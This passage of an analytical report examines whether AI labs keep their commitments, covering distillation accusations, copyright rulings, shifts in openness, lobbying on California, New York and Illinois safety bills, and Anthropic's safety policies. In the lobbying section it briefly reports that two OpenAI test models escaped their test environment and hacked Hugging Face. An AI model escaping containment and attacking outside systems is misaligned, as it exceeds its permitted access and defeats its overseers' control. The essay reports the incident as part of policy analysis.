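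The labs got little sympathy. *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* (Tangermann) quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "They robbed the robbers." *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that five months before the accusation, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works, to settle claims that it downloaded books from pirate sites to train its models. In China, the state-run Global Times carried a similar reply from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, an AI company that later appeared on Anthropic's list of seven. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

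OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial distillation" as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs or reasoning to help build or improve another. This definition helps OpenAI's critics because, with newspaper articles in place of a model's outputs or reasoning, it would describe what the New York Times accuses OpenAI of doing.

### What the courts have decided

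In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within two days of each other on lawsuits that authors had brought over AI training, William Alsup in a case against Anthropic and Vince Chhabria in one against Meta. Both found that training a language model on books was highly transformative and, on the facts before them, fair use. Neither group of authors had shown that the model reproduced their books.

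Lee (2025) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the judges disagreed about pirated copies. Alsup treated Anthropic's downloads as a separate use, building a library, and held that this use was not fair. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with their eventual purpose, training, and did not hold them against the company. But he also suggested that much AI training could be illegal because models might flood the market with new works that compete with the originals without copying them. Lee, a law professor who supports both findings of fair use, rejects both this suggestion and Alsup's broader remark that piracy is "irredeemably infringing", neither of which was necessary to the rulings.

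Anthropic had already won on the training claims, so the $1.5 billion settlement resolved claims about piracy and is not evidence that training on books is theft.

A case decided in February 2025 is closer to distillation. A federal court in Delaware rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, a startup that had copied summaries of legal points from the research service Westlaw to train a competing research tool. An appeals court heard the case in June 2026 and had not ruled by August, according to *License to Distill* by Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a counterweight to the big labs. The decision supports the labs' view that copying to compete is different from other copying, but the judge limited it to non-generative AI, and human editors, not a model, had written the summaries.

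### Could a lab enforce its ban?

In their 2025 article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubted that labs could enforce terms that forbid training on a model's answers. American copyright protects only human authorship, so the answers probably have no copyright. Even if they did, a lab that has assigned its rights in them to its customers would have little to sue over. Someone who trained a model on the answers could also plead fair use, and if the lab argued for a narrow reading of fair use, the authors suing it over its own training could cite that argument against it.

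That leaves contract law, under which the clauses differ in strength. Those that require accurate account details and forbid bypassing blocks would probably be enforceable, because they concern deception. The ban on training competing models is weaker, because federal copyright law can override a contract that works like a private copyright. In 2024 a judge ruled against X, formerly Twitter, on this ground after it sued the data company Bright Data for scraping its users' posts. Most contract claims survive this objection, and a paid agreement is stronger than the terms of a free website. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a distiller that buys transcripts of Claude's answers from a reseller may not be liable under it.

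Anthropic would have a good case against the Chinese labs but little chance of collecting damages from them. Its case would be much weaker against an American startup that paid for its account.

Anthropic also argued the other side of this question when Reddit sued it for scraping the site in breach of Reddit's user agreement. As Variant recounts, Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, which would have let it plead fair use. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument when deciding which court should hear the case, and Anthropic has since raised it again in state court. If the argument succeeds there, a distiller could use much the same reasoning against Anthropic's ban on training competing models.

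### Which part of the double standard survives

Several general rules could justify both the labs' own training and their complaints, provided the labs accept those rules even when the rules put them at a disadvantage.

One possible rule is that nobody should obtain material by fraud or by evading a block. Anthropic says the proxy services used false identities and stolen credit cards, which would put their customers in the wrong under this rule, whatever the law on training. Collecting a public web page involves no fraud, so critics who equate the two miss an important difference. But Anthropic's downloading of pirated books is hard to reconcile with the rule, and Reddit alleges that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance. If Reddit's allegations are true, Anthropic broke the rule it now invokes.

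A lab could also hold that copying is wrong when it spreads dangerous abilities without safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber attacks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Novels and newspaper articles pose no comparable danger, so a lab can consistently train on them and object to secret distillation. It can also defend its ban on sales to China for the same reason.

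However, the terms forbid much more than this rule requires, since they apply equally to reckless rivals and to careful ones with excellent safeguards. If safety were the main reason for the ban, a lab should be willing to make exceptions for careful developers, and outsiders can watch for such exceptions. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, do mention uses "expressly approved by Anthropic."

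The clauses best fit the commercial rule behind OpenAI's fair-use defence, which is that training is fair unless the result replaces the original in its market. The decision against Ross gives this rule some legal support, but nobody yet knows whether the labs would follow it when it goes against their interests.

The labs' treatment of honest customers still looks like a double standard, even though their complaints about fake accounts mostly are not. A company could pay for a genuine account, train a competing model on answers it owns, and add safeguards as good as the lab's. It would have deceived nobody and made nothing more dangerous. The lab could object only that it has a new competitor or that the customer signed a contract. The contract is an awkward argument for Anthropic, given what it has told the courts about Reddit's user agreement. OpenAI is in a somewhat better position because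 it lets publishers opt out, to the extent that it treats a refusal as binding.

Even what remains is weak evidence about reliability. The argument against Reddit is ordinary legal advocacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban using their models' output to build competing models, so the ban can't help anyone decide which of them to trust. Moonshot sets conditions too, though an American official has accused it of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Claude, which it disputes. Anyone can download K3, but according to Variant, companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their annual revenue passes $20 million.

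### A reversal on customers' conversations

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' conversations by default. Terms that took effect that October allow it to do so unless the customer opts out. Even after an opt-out, it may use conversations that the customer has rated or that its systems have flagged for safety review. Business customers kept the old arrangement, according to *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*, a summary of the company's announcement.

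This is a reversal, not a double standard. Anthropic told its customers about the change and let them refuse, which is more than it did for the writers whose books it downloaded. The change also brought it into line with OpenAI, which trains on consumers' conversations and offers a similar opt-out.

The reversal did not break a promise either, unless Anthropic had promised never to change the default. Its terms let it revise them at its discretion. But the reversal is relevant to safety frameworks, which a company can also rewrite whenever it likes. Anthropic gave up a protection that had set it apart from a rival, and it gained useful training data by doing so. Competitive pressure would push a lab in this direction, though a single change can't show that competition was the cause.

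### What the pirated books add

The downloaded books are better evidence about safety promises than anything in the terms of service, because the labs had a choice between a cheap method and a proper one. Anthropic could have bought the books and scanned them. At a guessed price of $20 a copy, half a million books would have cost $10 million, plus scanning. In internal emails that Lee cites, Meta's developers called a large pirate library "essential" for matching the best models. Competition overcame a scruple at Meta, and it would test a safety promise in a similar way.

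How far this carries over depends on what the companies believed. They may have thought the downloads were legal, and Chhabria's ruling shows that this belief was not absurd. Like double standards, the downloads are better evidence about whether a lab will keep procedural promises than about whether it will keep a promise to withhold a dangerous model, since it may want to withhold the model for safety's sake.

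ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may be an example of the opposite behaviour. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. The ban did ByteDance little harm when Zhang imposed it but presumably did more as competitors gained from copying. ByteDance does not appear in either of Anthropic's lists or in the American agencies' advisory. If the report is accurate, the company kept a rule that put it at a disadvantage to rivals that did distil, although the threat of American sanctions eventually gave it a selfish reason to do so.

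## Openness: promises to share and decisions to withhold

Labs have also changed their minds about how much of their work to share. A lab can release a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. It can publish its research, so that others can learn its methods. Or it can disclose facts about a model, such as what data went into it, how the lab tested it and who uses it.

A company that is open in one of these ways often isn't in the others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 for disclosure. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release the weights of their flagship models, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also release weights but averaged 30. Companies that call a model "open source" usually mean only that people can download it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of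 16 notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### OpenAI's founding statement and the email

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding statement, quoted by Fortune (2015), it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents "with the world," but it did not promise to release its models. Elon Musk, one of the founders, went further, arguing that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI," according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*.

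Within a month the founders were privately planning to share less. In an email that UPI (2024) dates to January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk and others that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup," according to OpenAI, which published the exchange after Musk sued. Sutskever's reason was that if powerful AI arrived suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

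So OpenAI expected to benefit from openness early and to stop sharing before the drawbacks appeared. People who joined because of the founding statement could not have known this. The public got some warning in April 2018, when OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

In an early mission statement, written when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI said it would not keep information private "for private benefit", though it expected to keep some technologies private for safety. Outsiders can check its decisions to withhold information against that statement.

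### From GPT-2 to the open models of 2025

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits the mission statement fairly well. When it announced this language model in February 2019, it released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months while watching for abuse, then released the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, though some researchers dismissed the exercise as publicity.

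OpenAI's decision to withhold details of GPT-4 is harder to reconcile with its promises to share. By March 2023 the company had a for-profit arm and was selling access to its models. Its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications." Sutskever told The Verge that month that competition was then the more important reason.

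OpenAI could reply that competition is also a safety reason for withholding information, because helping rivals catch up would speed up a dangerous race. That may well be true, but a leading lab could defend almost any trade secret this way, so under this interpretation the promise about private benefit ruled out very little.

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release it trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. The release counts in OpenAI's favour because it shows that the company has not moved only away from openness. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to change course. The success of DeepSeek's open R1 model that January led Sam Altman to say that OpenAI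 had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Two days after releasing the open models, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private.

### What Musk v. OpenAI settled

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. His original complaint was partly about openness. In it, he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). By the trial in spring 2026, the case was mostly about money and corporate structure. Musk claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business, and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves.

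On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI argued that the three-year limit for suing began in 2019 at the latest, when it set up its for-profit arm. Musk said that the breach was incomplete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

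The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins (Fortune, 2026). It also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

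During the dispute, each side published many private documents that suited it. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of quoting selectively from the private journal of Greg Brockman, another founder. Still, nobody seems to dispute the "Yup", and OpenAI says that in 2017 Musk demanded majority ownership and "absolute control" of a for-profit version. Both points count against Musk's complaint, but they do much less for OpenAI's standing with everyone else, since recruits and donors who relied on the founding statement never agreed to anything by email.

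### Meta becomes more selective

Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest case for openness of any big lab's chief executive. In a July 2024 letter, he argued that open-source AI would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies." He also acknowledged Meta's own interest. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*, reports that he wanted to avoid depending on a rival's closed system, as Meta had with Apple's. He added that Meta could afford to give models away because selling access to them wasn't its business. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to undercut the leaders with a free product.

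Zuckerberg's frankness about why Meta was open makes the company's behavior easier to predict. If Meta was open because it wasn't selling models, it should have become less open once it started selling them.

A year later, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back open-sourcing. It was not quite a reversal, because Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed so much that releasing them became irresponsible.

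In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without releasing the weights. In July, when it published *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, it opened an API like those its rivals use to sell access to their models. In August it released a small model openly, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Muse Spark 1.3, its strongest model yet, came out in September. At that point Meta hadn't decided whether to release the weights of 1.3 but still planned to release those of 1.2, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

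Meta followed through in October by releasing an open model with 816 billion parameters, apparently the open version of 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the model for free. It also says the model had extra safety training and met the thresholds in Meta's safety framework.

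By late 2026, Meta was releasing small models and older ones while keeping its best models closed at launch. This is roughly what the commercial forecast predicted, although a company that cared only about sales probably wouldn't give away a model one version behind its best. Safety would also explain the pattern. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it makes sense to watch how people misuse a hosted model first. The length of the delay could help distinguish the two explanations. If it depends on safety, Meta should release weights sooner for models that do better in safety tests. If it depends on sales, Meta should release them when it has a better product to replace the model, whatever the tests found.

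### xAI, Mistral and the view from behind

In 2023 Musk complained that OpenAI "was created as an open source" organisation and had become something else (Fortune, 2023). His own company, xAI, published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, weeks after he sued OpenAI. In February 2025 he said that xAI would open each version once its successor was mature, and he expected this to take a few months for Grok 2. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 that August, under a licence that forbids using the model to train other models. So xAI did roughly what Musk had said it would, somewhat late, but it kept its newest models closed while selling access to them, as OpenAI does.

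Musk could defend this by arguing that any lab that raised money as a charity owes the public more openness than an ordinary company does. That rule is reasonable, but his "Yup" suggests he didn't hold it in 2016.

xAI discloses very little about its models. It scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 index, level with the image company Midjourney at the bottom. It also went to court against a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A judge refused to block the law and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That is hard to square with Musk's complaint about OpenAI unless by openness he meant only weights.

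Mistral defended open weights in July 2026, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave it a failing grade for safety. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalised open models. It said that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everybody was itself a risk, and that open models under independent scrutiny were the check on it. The argument also suits Mistral's business, which depends on customers who want to adapt models and run them themselves. Yet in February 2024, when Mistral thought it had something better to sell, it launched its Mistral Large model without releasing the weights.

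Musk in 2015, Zuckerberg in 2024 and Mistral in 2026 all argued that AI should be open so that power doesn't concentrate, and all three were trying to catch up with a competitor. In May 2015 Altman had suggested to Musk that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build advanced AI first, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A lab that is behind has the least to lose by giving its models away. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but when a lab that is behind makes it, we learn little about what that lab would do if it were ahead. Of OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, only OpenAI has since taken the lead, and it became more closed.

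### Measuring disclosure

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was the first edition of the scores used above. Each edition has 100 indicators covering what went into a model, the model itself and its use after release. For example, the researchers check whether a company reveals how much energy the final training run used and whether it has published a whistleblower protection policy.

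| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

The averages are not strictly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and companies used them to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) credits the index and other interventions with improving transparency. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so these changes may explain part of the fall.

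The changes at individual companies are better evidence. Between 2024 and 2025 Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. All six faced the same new questions, so harder questions alone don't easily explain why some fell much further than others. Mistral probably lost points because it didn't submit a report in 2025, but Anthropic didn't submit one either and lost only 5.

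Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. They were the two that had made openness part of their public identity. Anthropic, which has never released the weights of a Claude model, outscored both in 2025. Six companies are too few to prove much, but among them a reputation for openness was a poor guide to later disclosure.

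### Safety or self-interest?

Labs have a real safety reason to keep model weights private, since anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away. Keeping weights private also lets a lab make people pay for access. A lab worried about misuse and a lab interested only in revenue would both keep their best weights private, so this decision is little evidence of whether a lab is reliable. Withholding a finished model from paying customers as well would be stronger evidence, because the lab would give up revenue.

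Outsiders can also judge whether safety explains a lab's secrecy by looking at what else it withholds. Wan and colleagues found companies most opaque about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Secrecy about computing power may slow rivals, and secrecy about data may deprive copyright plaintiffs of evidence. Safety is a poor explanation for withholding facts such as a company's water use, which would not help anyone build a weapon, or the overlap between its training data and the tests it was scored on. No company adequately disclosed that overlap, although it directly affects whether the company's advertised results are meaningful.

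Companies tend to publish their risk evaluations, as a lab that cared about safety would, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Disclosure is most convincing when it helps outsiders but doesn't benefit the company, such as when a company promptly reports a security breach or a test that its model failed.

Concern for their reputation seems to lead companies to disclose a moderate amount. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five were in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid ranking especially low but have little reason to aim high. If the same is true of safety promises, public pressure might keep a lab from doing much worse than its peers but not persuade it to make sacrifices that they refuse to make.

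Outsiders trying to forecast whether labs will keep their commitments can learn more from OpenAI's early promise about private benefit than from any lab's decision to keep weights closed. OpenAI made the promise publicly when it had little to sell and, by its own account, later withheld information partly because of competition. Like the case of the pirated books, this is stronger evidence about procedural promises, such as promises to report test results, than about promises to withhold a dangerous model.

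## Regulation: public support and private lobbying

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told Congress that a new government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. Such a law would ease competitive pressure because it would bind every lab. Critics therefore watch closely how labs respond when a legislature proposes binding rules. Lobbying is also more directly related to the safety promises than copyright is, because several of the bills would have made parts of those promises law.

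### OpenAI's lobbying from 2022 to 2025

A month after Altman's testimony, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents TIME had obtained from the European Commission. In September 2022 OpenAI had sent European officials a white paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk" under the draft AI Act. That label carried legal duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI also asked the officials to scrap an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and put "foundation models" in a separate category, which OpenAI supported, with fewer duties.

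The white paper described OpenAI's own safeguards at length. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about such measures but refused when anyone proposed to "set that as a regulatory floor." OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a great deal since. OpenAI could also have changed its mind before Altman's testimony, since it wrote the paper eight months earlier, before it released ChatGPT. But in the same month as the testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the warning.

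A company could justify both supporting regulation in public and lobbying against it in private if it believed that governments should license the very powerful systems of the future but regulate today's lightly. Such a company should have become more willing to accept binding rules as its models improved.

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models submit safety plans and face liability for catastrophic harm. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would also have required annual independent audits and set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

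OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it shared his goal but opposed his bill. It argued that frontier models raise national security questions, which are the federal government's responsibility, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It listed the voluntary commitments that it and other labs had made at the White House among the efforts already under way. Wiener answered that his bill only asked large labs to do "what they’ve already committed to doing," according to *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

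If OpenAI sincerely preferred federal law, it should have backed a federal bill that would have burdened it. Its letter named three bills it had endorsed, which it said gave congressional backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and supported AI education. None of those measures would have required a lab to test or withhold a model.

The White House commitments were meant as a bridge to regulation, but the letter also used them to argue against a law that would have enforced something similar. Avoiding a law is one benefit a lab can get from a promise before having to keep it.

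In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal pre-emption, which would let federal law override state AI laws. There were almost no federal rules to take their place. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

By August California was considering SB 53, a milder bill from Wiener. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not mention the bill by name. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already worked with the agency. Lehane's proposal would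 have let a company satisfy California's rules by signing the code or a federal agreement, even if it did not do what the state required.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, says the company consistently worked to weaken it. Calvin is a party to the dispute, and OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on the bill.

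The bill got weaker. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the concessions to opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of internally used models. The committee's summary lists several trade groups as opponents but not OpenAI, so it is hard to say how many of these changes OpenAI caused.

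### OpenAI's change of direction in 2026

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI turned to the states. Lehane's plan, which he calls "reverse federalism", is for large states to copy one another's laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he said openly that his reason was that states like California were going to regulate anyway, and the only question was what kind of regulation they would choose.

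Illinois considered two very different kinds of AI bill in spring 2026. One was SB 3444, which PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* dates to February 2026. It would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did at least $1 billion of damage, provided the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on stricter liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, said that courts don't usually consider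 a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous.

In May OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, which resembles California's law but adds annual audits by an independent third party. Several technology trade groups opposed the audits. Calvin told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to push for a version without the audits and was pleasantly surprised. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

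This endorsement is some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI backed the bill before it passed, when much of its industry opposed it, and the bill contained a duty that both California and New York had dropped.

In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. Two models it was testing had escaped their test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI reported this, although no California rule required it to. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that the legislative session was in its final days, so the request had an uncertain chance of success. OpenAI risked little by making a request that legislators probably couldn't grant in time. However,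 it had already accepted some of the burden of stronger security by pausing some work on a model called Astra until it had better security.

In a September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) went further and called for mandatory federal safety rules, common ways of measuring progress towards AI that improves itself, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on AI auditors and one on independent safety assessors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

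That is a better explanation than most companies give for a reversal. OpenAI could name what it had learned, and the change was towards stricter rules. The endorsement may have mattered even though all four bills had already passed the legislature, because the governor could still have vetoed them, and Lehane had told Politico that governors' offices are where the "buck stops."

The same post lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported." According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not support it until Newsom had signed it. The statement is literally true, but a reader who didn't know the history would think OpenAI had supported the bill before it was signed. This is a minor point, but it is better evidence about the company's candour than the lobbying is, because a company can lobby against a bill and still be open about it afterwards.

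### Whose money is it?

Super PACs are American political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, partly funds a super PAC network called Leading the Future. Politico reported that the network had spent well over $1 million trying to defeat a congressional candidate who was the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. OpenAI says it has supported that law.

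OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) says that Brockman and his wife gave the money in a personal capacity. It also says that OpenAI has not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the company does not direct Leading the Future and cannot see into its operations. The statement adds, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI," and asks people to judge the company by its public statements and actions.

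The disclaimer is plausible as a claim about who pays and who decides, and it would be unfair to count every employee's donation as company policy. But Brockman, as president, helps run the company and would presumably have a say in any decision to withhold a model. His views are therefore relevant to forecasting that decision, and his donations are evidence of those views even if the disclaimer is true. The evidence is weak, because a donor can dislike one law or candidate and still want a dangerous model kept off the market.

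Judging OpenAI by its public conduct, as it has requested, also leaves out much of its lobbying. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful with the governors of California and New York, and the public sees little of those conversations. Newsom's spokesperson said it was false that any one interest had engineered his decisions.

### What the laws make enforceable

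SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, defined in the law as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) makes it a violation for a large developer to fail "to comply with its own frontier AI framework," or to make materially false statements about whether it has complied. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

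New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Must follow own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
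| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The RAISE Act was tougher when New York's legislature first passed it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The legislature's version also included an audit, which was dropped after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Calvin attributes much of the weakening to OpenAI's pressure on Governor Kathy Hochul. When she signed the Act, Hochul gave a different reason, that the bill had imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

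Europe's code of practice similarly requires the companies that sign it to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, and a company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI signed, but its critics say it had first helped weaken the code. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026) cites an investigation by two lobbying watchdogs, which found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had shaped the code and softened its duties on copyright and discrimination. Nemitz is a former European Commission official who favours stronger regulation.

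These American laws give voluntary promises some legal force, but each company decides how much. If a lab's framework says it will not release a model above some threshold, releasing one becomes a violation, but a lab that says only that it "may" consider a delay makes no enforceable commitment. A lab can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company kept its commitments. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous.

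The penalties are small for companies of this size. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Most of the laws' force must therefore come from the embarrassment of an official finding that a company broke its word.

### Anthropic's two safety policies

Anthropic has generally been friendlier to these bills than OpenAI, but it asked for substantial changes to SB 1047, and ControlAI criticizes it for that lobbying. After Wiener made some of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the bill was still before the legislature, and later supported Illinois's audits.

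Anthropic also opposed the liability shield in SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." This counts in its favour, because the shield would have protected Anthropic too. It doesn't count for much, since experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass and Anthropic's rivals would have had the same protection.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation matches what the company says in public, so it doesn't create the kind of gap that Brockman's money does. But it may also help elect people who write rules that suit Anthropic.

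The most serious charge against Anthropic concerns what it did after SB 53 passed. In its letter supporting the bill, which the Assembly committee reproduced, Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and other labs already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. It also warned that without the law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs." According to Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog project that tracks the labs' policies, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law shortly before it took effect. Gallagher says this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where California could not enforce them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central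 promise to pause.

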